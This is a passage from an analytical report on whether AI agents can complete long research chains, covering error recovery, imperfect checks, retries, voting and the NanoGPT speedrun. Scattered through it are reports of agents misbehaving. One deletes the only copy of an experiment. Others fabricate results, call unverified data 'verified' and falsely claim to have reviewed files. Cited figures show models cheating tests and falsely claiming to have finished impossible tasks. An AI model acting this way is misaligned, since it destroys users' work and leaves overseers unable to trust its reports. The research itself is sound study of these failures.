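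After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake. If both figures cover the same runs, then in at least 31% the agent noticed that something was wrong but still failed, so noticing a mistake was often not enough to recover from it. A step was also 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This fits with self-conditioning, but it is weaker evidence than the adding task, because an agent in a difficult part of a task would make several mistakes in a row even if none caused the next.

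In the three-state model, repairing 30.5% of mistakes would let an agent finish a chain only about 44% longer. The true repair rate per mistake is probably higher than 30.5%, because a run with three mistakes counts as a recovery only if the agent overcomes all three. On the other hand, the benchmark can score a run as solved even when it contains serious mistakes. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, it made up a result instead of computing it.

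How well agents handled their mistakes depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents repairing software often didn't notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment kept returning detailed feedback, such as the output of failed tests. Agents working in the command line more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck, because their environment gave them less help. Changing the scaffold made little difference to whether agents recovered. Nearly three-quarters of the runs came from command-line tasks, so the overall figure of 30.5% mostly reflects those and may be too low for programming.

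Rahman and colleagues tested whether six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake in the record of another model's run. At best, they found 26.8% of first mistakes in the software runs and 32.3% in the command-line runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but each either raised too many false alarms or missed too many real failures.

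Training seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a model of only 4 billion parameters on the human labels, and it found the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger models did. It also worked on the biology runs, a field it had not seen in training. The large models may therefore have done poorly more because of what their developers trained them to do than because of the limits of language models.

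No comparable repair rate seems to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The runs that Rahman and colleagues studied were also short compared with a research project, averaging about 10 to 33 steps depending on the field.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Wang and colleagues traced the mistakes in 95 failed runs to see why repair fails. Most of the runs came from teams of agents answering questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, the researchers noted where the fatal mistake occurred, when it became visible, and whether anything in the record contradicted it before then.

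The mistakes happened early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In the question-answering runs, the median gap between a mistake and its visible effect was about two-thirds of the run's length. In 42% of the runs, the original mistake was a bad decision made with adequate information. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a lookup it never performed.

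In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on anyway. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

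An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Some response followed in 34 of those 95 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the mistake. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the previous one, so its new actions led back to the same loop.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to a saved copy of its earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the agent's instructions or its rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Repairing these runs means working out which belief was wrong and then redoing everything that depended on it.

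These numbers should be treated with caution, partly because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no human annotations to compare it with directly. As a partial check, they took 88 runs in which human readers had earlier marked the decisive step. Claude's result was within one step of theirs in 59% of these, although Claude and the readers were answering slightly different questions. Most of the systems are also older, and their software sometimes caused the failures. In the larger collection that supplied many of the runs, 26 of the 58 failures of the longest-running type involved a crash caused by a content filter, and in 25 of those the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

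Most importantly, the study includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often repair works. Runs in which an agent repaired every serious mistake would have succeeded and so would be missing. The study does contain some signs that repair works. In 11 runs, Claude placed the fatal mistake later than the human readers had, mostly because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of a different one.

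Agents' reports of their own checking are a weak safeguard. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped some of the files they were asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files.

### Sudden derailment

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long tasks, finds that long runs often either go fine or derail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will happen. If small errors built up independently, success would instead fall smoothly as tasks got longer. The survey concludes that independence is a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law.

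Their main example is Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs. But every model fell into a destructive loop in some runs, and rarely recovered. These collapses did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

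In the three-state model, a collapse like this is a contaminated state with r close to zero. It may also be less sudden than it looks, because a run can seem fine long after it has gone wrong if a typical mistake enters early and its effects appear much later. The survey mentions work on coding agents in which measurable signs of strain appeared before a failure became visible, which suggests that some collapses could be caught early.

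Derailment does less harm to automation when it is easy to spot. An agent stuck in an obvious loop wastes some computing power, but whoever is running it can stop it and start another. Most of the damage comes from runs that go wrong but still look productive.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in a controlled way to find where agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. In some of these domains they added necessary steps to a task, and in others they joined several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs, using GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models.

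Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions in the website and robot tasks, and later in the operating system and database tasks. This differs from pᴺ with a constant p, which has no level stretch before it falls. The difference suggests that some longer tasks are harder for reasons beyond the number of steps, perhaps because the agent has more to keep track of.

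The failures in HORIZON support the same conclusion. Bad plans for parts of the task accounted for many of them, as did forgetting. Sometimes the relevant information had dropped out of the context window, but in other cases it was still there and the agent ignored it. For instance, an agent might correctly filter a shop's products for new items, then after a long search put a refurbished one in the basket. No error message appears, because the shop sells both.

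*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a similar result for web agents. Their success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history, mainly because the agents lost track of the goal and got into loops. Newer models have since overtaken those used in this study and in HORIZON, so the exact breaking points are probably out of date. HORIZON also relied largely on a language model to classify the causes of failure, and compared that model's labels with human labels on only 40 runs.

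### Which mistakes do agents catch?

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of loud and silent mistakes. Kraishan gave agents 24 multi-stage tasks, such as booking travel, trading or managing files, and made one tool misbehave once during the task. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an explicit error: the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected the agent's request because an input's name had changed. In the fourth, the tool seemed to work but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing one item.

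Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with the wrong value. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had not interfered. Some of those reports were justified, since the tasks produce a few real errors themselves. The wrong value therefore raised the rate of reported problems by about 32 percentage points, half as much as an explicit error did. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

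Reasoning did not help agents notice faults either. Kraishan compared versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without reasoning. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Both versions recovered about equally often. This is compatible with the results of Sinha and colleagues, who tested whether a model's old errors cause new ones. A model can avoid new errors without noticing old ones, for example by adding correctly to a wrong number.

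Noticing a fault also affected the outcome less than one might expect. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left files, bookings and other records in the same state as an undisturbed run by the same model. By this measure, only the missing tool clearly did harm, and wrong values did not. But the fault changed what the agent saw only once and left the underlying records intact, so an agent that passed a wrong number on to its user could still count as recovered, even though in research that number is often the whole result.

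The six models were small or fairly old by late 2026, and newer models may well notice more. A language model judged whether they had noticed a fault, and it agreed with a human reader 86% of the time. But in recorded runs, stronger agents also recover better when feedback from the environment shows what went wrong. Agents are fairly good at noticing mistakes that trigger a warning, and they can often repair them if the feedback also shows what to change. They are much worse at noticing mistakes that produce a plausible result.

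This difference limits how much agents can gain from better repair. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and nine in ten mistakes are loud and the rest are silent. Without repair, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. If it repairs 95% of the loud mistakes and none of the silent ones, it has the same chance of completing about 480 steps without an unrepaired mistake, and more than two-thirds of the remaining mistakes are silent. Repairing every loud mistake would raise the number of steps only to about 690. To get further, the agent would have to make fewer silent mistakes, or someone would have to make them loud, for example by adding a test that fails whenever the training text contains questions from the exam.

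## Can many parallel attempts make up for unreliable ones?

An agent that never repairs its mistakes can still succeed if someone runs it from the start enough times and throws away the bad runs. How much compute this takes depends mostly on how early they throw those runs away.

Suppose a project has ten stages, an agent gets each stage right half the time, and one wrong stage ruins everything after it. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so one success takes about 1,024 complete runs on average. A 90% chance of at least one success takes about 2,360 runs, because the probability that all n runs fail, (1 − 1/1,024)ⁿ, falls to 10% at roughly that n.

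If a perfect check follows each stage and the agent repeats the stage until it passes, each stage takes two attempts on average. The project then takes about 20 stage attempts, and 26 are enough more than 90% of the time. The unchecked runs use 10,240 stage attempts per success, about 500 times as many. If the project had 20 stages, it would need an average of 40 stage attempts with checks and more than a million complete runs without them. With N stages and a success rate of p per stage, the averages are N/p stage attempts with checks and 1/pᴺ complete runs without them, so checking makes the work grow linearly rather than exponentially with the number of stages.

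Less frequent checks fall in between. If the agent must finish m stages before each check, the ten-stage project takes about 10 × 2ᵐ stage attempts, so each extra stage between checks doubles the total. That is about 40 attempts with a check after every second stage and 320 with a check after every fifth.

The agent doesn't need unlimited retries either. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the success rate of a chain when the agent can try each step at most r times. In this report's notation, that rate is (1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ᴺ. In the example, four tries per step give a 52% chance of finishing, and seven give 92%. The paper also points out that time and cost limit r in practice.

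An agent that is wrong half the time can therefore complete a long project with little extra work, roughly as defenders of automation claim, if somebody can recognise a correct stage every time and each retry has an independent chance of success. Neither condition is safe to assume in research.

### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose the check accepts 90% of correct stages and a fraction f of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at a stage, 500 are right and 500 are wrong. The check accepts 450 of the right ones and 500 × f of the wrong ones. With f at 0.1 that makes 50 wrong ones, so 450 of the 500 accepted attempts, or 90%, are right. This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is:

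P(right, given accepted) = 0.9p / (0.9p + f(1 − p))

If the check's errors are independent from stage to stage, the chance that all ten accepted stages are right is the chance that a single accepted stage is right, raised to the tenth power.

| Wrong stages accepted (f) | Accepted stage is right | All ten are right | Average stage attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 90% | 22 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 20 |
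| 50% | 64% | 1% | 14 |

Even when a check rejects nine out of ten wrong stages, about two-thirds of the finished projects contain an error. Projects finish fastest with the worst check, so someone who judged checks by the number of completed projects would prefer it, although only about one in 83 of those projects is correct.

The same check also becomes less trustworthy as the work gets harder. If f, the share of wrong results the check accepts, is 10%, an accepted stage is right 90% of the time when the agent succeeds on half its attempts, but 50% of the time when it succeeds on a tenth of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks only at the end. About one in 1,024 complete runs gives a correct result, and a final check with f at 1% would accept about ten wrong ones. A result that passed would have an 8% chance of being right.

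If a checker sometimes accepts wrong solutions, running more attempts does not raise the percentage of accepted solutions that are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about unit tests and language models that judge answers. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, does not have this problem, which is one reason why making many attempts suits formal mathematics better than most research.

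One remedy is to add a second check. If two checks each accept 10% of wrong stages and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong stages pass both, and the chance that all ten stages are right rises from 35% to 88%. If both checks miss the same mistakes, the second adds almost nothing. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), when language-model judges tend to miss the same mistakes, adding more judges can even make wrong answers more likely to be accepted, because a majority vote repeats the shared mistake.

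It also finds that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often. In the formula, a better agent raises both p, which helps, and f, which hurts. If p rose from 50% to 70% while f rose from 1% to 10%, the chance that ten accepted stages were all correct would fall from 90% to 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why anyone relying on a check has to measure it again when the agent changes.

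### Attempts that fail together

Retries also don't help if they fail for the same reason. Suppose one agent always solves half of all tasks and never solves the other half, while a second agent has an even chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but after ten attempts at each task, the first has still solved only half of them and the second has solved about 99.9%.

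METR's data include repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. Nguyen and Fithian grouped these attempts by model and task and found that in about 83% of the groups, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human.

The success rate at a given task length overstates how much retries would help, because a model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks solves some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. But the 83% includes unanimous successes, which need no retry. A task that a model solves 99% of the time will usually produce a unanimous set even if its failures have no shared cause. The comparison with 60% also partly reflects differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

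Failing every attempt at a task doesn't prove that an agent can't do it. METR usually makes about six attempts, and an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all six 53% of the time. Twenty-two attempts would give that agent a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Differences in difficulty do not seem to fully explain why runs tend to succeed or fail together, though. Nguyen and Fithian gave every task its own difficulty but still allowed for extra correlation between runs of the same model on the same task, because a model can be better or worse at a particular task than the task's general difficulty suggests. Temporary faults that spoil several runs at once are probably not the main cause of the correlation. Zhao found little sign that runs launched together agreed more than runs launched at different times, although his test could easily have missed a modest effect.

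The best recent evidence comes from computer security. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave eleven current agents 250 software projects into which the researchers had inserted vulnerabilities. The agents had to find and fix the flaws without being told what or where they were. An automatic test accepted a repair only if it blocked the attack and the software still worked. Each agent made four independent attempts at every task:

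| Agent | Average success per attempt | Solved at least once in four | Expected with equal odds on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 96.8% |

The last column shows what four independent attempts would achieve if every task were equally hard. Retries help, but far less than that. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts and 68 on none, so retries could make a difference on only the other 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks, so it gained much more from retries and ended up slightly ahead of Astra.

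The cheaper agent's attempts cost about 4 cents each, against $3.87 for Astra. Four of its attempts solved more tasks than one attempt by Astra, at about a twenty-fourth of the price. This illustrates the defenders' argument, but the result depends on the hidden test that identified the successful attempt. A company repairing its own software would have to write that test itself.

Using different models helps too. Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for Claude alone. This comparison overstates the benefit of mixing models a little, because the three agents made twelve attempts per task and Claude made four. All eleven agents together solved 230 tasks, only four more than those three, and 20 tasks remained unsolved after 44 attempts each. Some of these failures may have little to do with ability, since Gonzalez-Pumariega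 and colleagues counted an attempt as failed if the model's safety filter refused it. Refusals can be a shared cause of failure across attempts, because asking again often produces the same refusal.

Agents are less consistent on other kinds of work. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking workflows, a Gemini model made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks in one setting. It solved 19 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and never solved the remaining 6. A Claude Opus model had mixed results on 11 tasks, always solved 6 and never solved 8. Retries would therefore have helped Gemini more, though 25 tasks are too few to say by how much.

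### How success grows with more attempts

Researchers had found that a model's average success on a set of problems keeps rising with more attempts, but approaches 100% slowly, following a power law. Yet if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the records of older language models that had attempted 128 mathematics problems many times. The failure rate on each problem did shrink exponentially. The average improved more slowly because a minority of problems had tiny success rates, and after enough attempts those were almost the only ones left unsolved.

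The effect is easy to see if success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A problem with success rate p has a (1 − p)ᵏ chance of remaining unsolved after k attempts. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1 / (k + 1), the share of problems still unsolved. One attempt therefore solves half of the problems, nine solve 90%, and 99 solve 99%. An agent with a 50% chance on every problem would pass 99% after seven attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that progress slows in this way when enough problems have success rates close to zero, and that the concentration of problems near zero determines how slow it is.

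In practice, some problems may be out of a model's reach however many attempts it gets. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, picked ten problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. GPT-5 had not solved any of the ten in earlier runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 got 100 more attempts at each problem and solved none. Epoch guessed that models of that period could solve less than 70% of the collection, even counting every problem that any of them solved in any attempt. Newer, better models have since solved more than 70%.

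Correlated failures also make an imperfect check much more dangerous. Suppose the earlier agent, which always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, has a check that accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If it attempts each of 1,000 tasks once, the check accepts 450 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead retries each task up to 100 times, until the check accepts an answer, it gets all 500 solvable tasks accepted. But each unsolvable task has a 63% chance that the check accepts at least one of 100 wrong answers, so about 317 of these tasks are counted as successes instead of being reported as failures. Only 61% of the accepted answers are now right, although neither the agent nor the check has changed.

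A practical defence is to record how many attempts each result took. In this example nearly every real success passes within the first three tries, so an answer that passes on the eightieth deserves suspicion. This works less well when real successes are rare, as they usually are in research.

More attempts cannot always replace a longer one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the number of attempts from the number of times an agent may interact with its environment within each attempt. Some tasks require information that the agent can get only by acting and looking at the result, and no number of shorter attempts makes up for missing those interactions. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, found a similar limit. Three short attempts did as well as one long session when the model succeeded early, but the long session did better when a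 short attempt would have ended before the first success. Agents in that study could also save what they had learned for later tasks, including wrong beliefs, so attempts that share a memory are not independent even if they run separately.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest demonstration of redundancy uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. The leading models of 2025 were reliable only up to five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution themselves.

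Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk version without a wrong move. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next request. Because no request included the rest of the history, old mistakes could not cause new ones.

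Several copies of the model answered each request, and the system accepted the first answer to get three votes ahead of every other answer. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single alternative, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability:

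1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If each vote were right 99.9% of the time, roughly the model's success rate with short answers, a single vote per move would have almost no chance of getting through a million moves. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises just slightly faster than the length of the task. If each agent had to make many moves before a vote, the cost would rise exponentially with that number, for the same reason it does when checks are further apart.

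Voting works as a check here only because the copies rarely make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. Correlated errors were still the main threat, even in such a uniform task. In the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the system tried to rescue badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent.

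One objection is that a short computer program solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they used the puzzle only to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks. Their reply is fair, and the result refutes the idea that any fixed error rate must ruin a long enough chain. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the result as an example of a more general principle, that splitting up a task and cross-checking the pieces can keep errors from growing with depth.

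Research lacks almost all the conditions that made this possible on the puzzle. The researchers knew the right strategy and gave it to the model. They knew what counted as a step, every step was tiny, and each had one correct answer, so the system could count votes by looking for identical replies. A few lines of text described everything needed for the next step. In a research project, much of the work is deciding what the next step should be, and ten sensible researchers might propose ten different experiments. Meyerson and colleagues call this part insight, as opposed to execution, and leave it mostly to future work.

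Voting also needs a model that is usually right. In the ten-stage example, the agent is right half the time, so voting doesn't help if its wrong attempts all give the same answer. If it were right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would lower its success rate to 23%. The right answer can still win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. But the mistakes that matter most in research are often ones that many attempts share, such as using a standard method that doesn't suit the data.

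### The best of a thousand useless ideas

Parallel research can also produce selection error, even if no agent makes a mistake, because the highest score is likely to be one that chance has raised. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes to the way a model learns, and none of them has any effect. The measured scores still vary, because training involves chance and every test has a limited number of questions. If this noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of the 1,000 changes will appear to raise the score by about 3.2 points on average, compared with about 1.5 points for the best of ten.

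An ordinary significance test does not help much, because it would let through one useless change in twenty, or about 50 of the 1,000. To keep the risk of even one false discovery at 5%, the agents would have to ignore any gain smaller than about 3.9 standard deviations. They would then miss many real but modest improvements.

The search is still useful despite selection error. Suppose the true effects of the changes also vary, with a standard deviation half that of the noise. The winner would then look about 3.6 points better than average but really be about 0.7 points better. Four-fifths of the apparent gain would be luck, but choosing the winner would still be much better than picking a change at random. Believing the 3.6-point figure does harm, especially if the next ten experiments are designed to explain it.

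The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh data. The new score has new noise, so it is an unbiased estimate, and getting it takes only one more measurement. Keeping the data fresh is harder. If agents test a thousand winners on the same reserved questions and keep the best, they are selecting on those questions too.

Replication takes more compute. Averaging n runs divides training noise by the square root of n, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 runs. Doing this for all 1,000 changes would take 100,000 runs. Trying each change once and then repeating only the best 20 a hundred times each would take 3,000. If all 20 were useless and the agents discarded the first-round scores, the best would appear to improve the score by only about 0.2 points. This plan may still drop a good change that scored badly in the first round by chance.

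Larger training runs can catch changes that help small models but not big ones, which repeating small runs cannot do. They are also the most expensive remedy, because a single large run can use as much computing power as 100 small ones. The supply of computing power therefore limits how far parallel search can go.

None of these remedies removes an error that every run shares. If the cleaning script from the duplicates example lets test questions into the training text, all 100 repetitions will show a false improvement, and averaging them will make it look more certain. A larger run with the same script would probably show the same false improvement, but fresh test questions would expose the leak.

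### Errors that reviewers also miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues against hasty automation because of shared errors of this kind. The paper considers a case in which agents do most alignment research, which tries to make sure that AI systems do what people intend. Even if these agents honestly try to help, undetected systematic errors in their work could lead to a convincing safety case for a dangerous system.

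The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear standard of success. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies, experts may reasonably disagree. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice, so the training itself raises f in the earlier formula.

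They expect agents to make some mistakes that no human would, which reviewers are therefore unlikely to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for hidden goals might store the test in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each result. Since copies of one model share their training, their errors may be more correlated than those of different people.

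A shared false assumption can make a body of evidence much weaker than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each suggesting that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the odds that the model is dangerous start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of danger falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, or 50 times higher, even if every paper reports its own experiment correctly. An eleventh paper with the same assumption would hardly change that probability.

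The paper offers an argument and examples but does not measure how often such errors occur. Some of its examples are relevant to retries. It cites developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. The calculation with hopeless tasks assumed that wrong answers pass the check only by accident. An agent that tries to get past the check would produce false successes after fewer attempts.

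People share blind spots too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same kinds of error. For decades, physicists believed in an ether that carried light. In most fields later experiments expose such mistakes, but if researchers wrongly judge a powerful system safe, it might cause harm before anyone can correct the error.

Capability research, which aims to make AI more capable, is easier to check, in their view, because it usually targets something measurable. If an idea only seemed to improve a model, it won't improve the next model trained with it, so the error wastes time and computing power but is soon discovered. Undetected errors are therefore a bigger worry in safety research than in capability research. But capability research still involves fuzzy decisions, such as which benchmark to trust and which direction to drop.

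*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) automates part of alignment work, but it similarly covers only problems that benchmarks or automatic audits can measure, and warns that its findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. To test agents on such research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving them the notes and code of real projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The agents would continue from there, and reviewers who already knew how the project turned out could count the errors that had looked convincing.

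## Is AI research really a deep chain in which one error is fatal?

The sceptics claim that results in AI research depend on long sequences of earlier results, and that an error anywhere in the sequence destroys what follows. Adams, who put forward the 99.9% figure, calls AI research "necessarily deep" and says that if the model gets one part wrong, "your chain breaks". The first claim could be true without the second. For example, programmers have built on the same code for decades even though it has always contained bugs.

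How much damage one error does depends largely on how researchers search. In a breadth-first search, they try many independent changes to the same starting point and keep the ones that help, so an error in one trial spoils only that trial. In a depth-first search, each finding decides the next question, so a wrong answer can waste months of work. The researcher with the duplicate documents is searching breadth-first if removing duplicates is one of thirty changes she is testing, and depth-first if she plans the next year's experiments around the result.

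### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows how one kind of AI research accumulates. Contestants must train a 124-million-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its error on unseen web text falls to a fixed level. Whoever beats the record publishes the code, and the next contestant starts from that code.

METR (2026) examined the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With help from an AI coding agent, METR rated how non-obvious each idea was. The ideas rated shallow or moderate, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, made training about 21 times faster. Because speedups multiply, the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

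This makes the speedrun look like a long chain of mostly easy steps, but the chain also includes harder work done outside the contest. Techniques that contestants imported from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, whereas ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. One record gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a library that was much harder to create than to adopt. As contestants used up the easy imports, they had to invent more. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an invented idea, compared with a third of those since.

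The speedrun also had a silent error. For months, the compiled code ignored a setting called window_size while contestants kept building on that code. An AI system called Station eventually found the bug. The records from those months still counted, because each one had to reach the target in less time than the previous one, whatever its author believed about the setting. Progress continued, though the bug may have slowed the runs somewhat and could have misled anyone who changed the setting and saw no effect.

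### Can agents build on their own work?

In 2025, AI agents mostly could not reproduce speedups that people had already found. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Bingchen Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for one speedrun record and asked them to match the next. Without hints, the agents recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. With hints, the best result was about 46%. That agent used OpenAI's o3-mini and received pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining the change.

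The researchers then made this agent start each task from its own previous code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second (compared with about 60% when it started from human code) and none of the third. Sceptics would expect this pattern.

Two features of the test probably made the decline steeper, though. The benchmark scores the agent's time against the human record times, so an agent that falls short on one step starts the next with a deficit. The hints also described changes to the human code, which the agent no longer had.

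Newer agents have done much better on another version of the contest, where the goal is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training) and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

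The agents borrowed heavily from people's ideas, and when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they could not improve on the baseline. The staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes an August test of 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so these figures are for the best runs.

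Fable 5 built on its own improvements for days, so the collapse by the third step is not a fixed limit on agents. But it had a good check on its results. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by luck about once in a thousand tries.

The better agents also revisited their earlier work after each improvement, removing parts of the recipe one at a time and dropping whatever no longer helped. Kimi K3, for example, deleted two changes that had produced an earlier record because a later change had made them useless. Its recipe improved even after losing those two steps, so it was not much like a chain in which every step depends on the one before.

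But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and results on the original, timed contest are weaker. METR (2026) let six agents spend up to $10,000 each, starting from record 78. The best two sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, about as much as one or two human contributions do. The contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

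By March 2026, four official records credited an AI system together with a person. METR rated all four ideas shallow or moderate, but it also found them similar to recent human contributions, and four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The evidence so far suggests that agents can build up many small improvements when each one is reliably tested. There is much weaker evidence on whether they can develop a line of ideas into something new.

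### A few large gains or many small ones?

If progress comes from many small and fairly independent gains, breadth-first agents could produce a lot of it. The recent part of the speedrun fits this. Since January 2025, contestants have cut the training time by 57%, and no single record contributed more than 8%.

The history of AI research does not look like a deep chain. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms responsible. They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

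The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Another difference from the simple chain is that steps in research interact. The second of two improvements is often worth less because the first already provides part of the same gain.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain much more of the progress once they allowed for gains that grow with scale. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 levels of computing power, made up roughly as follows:

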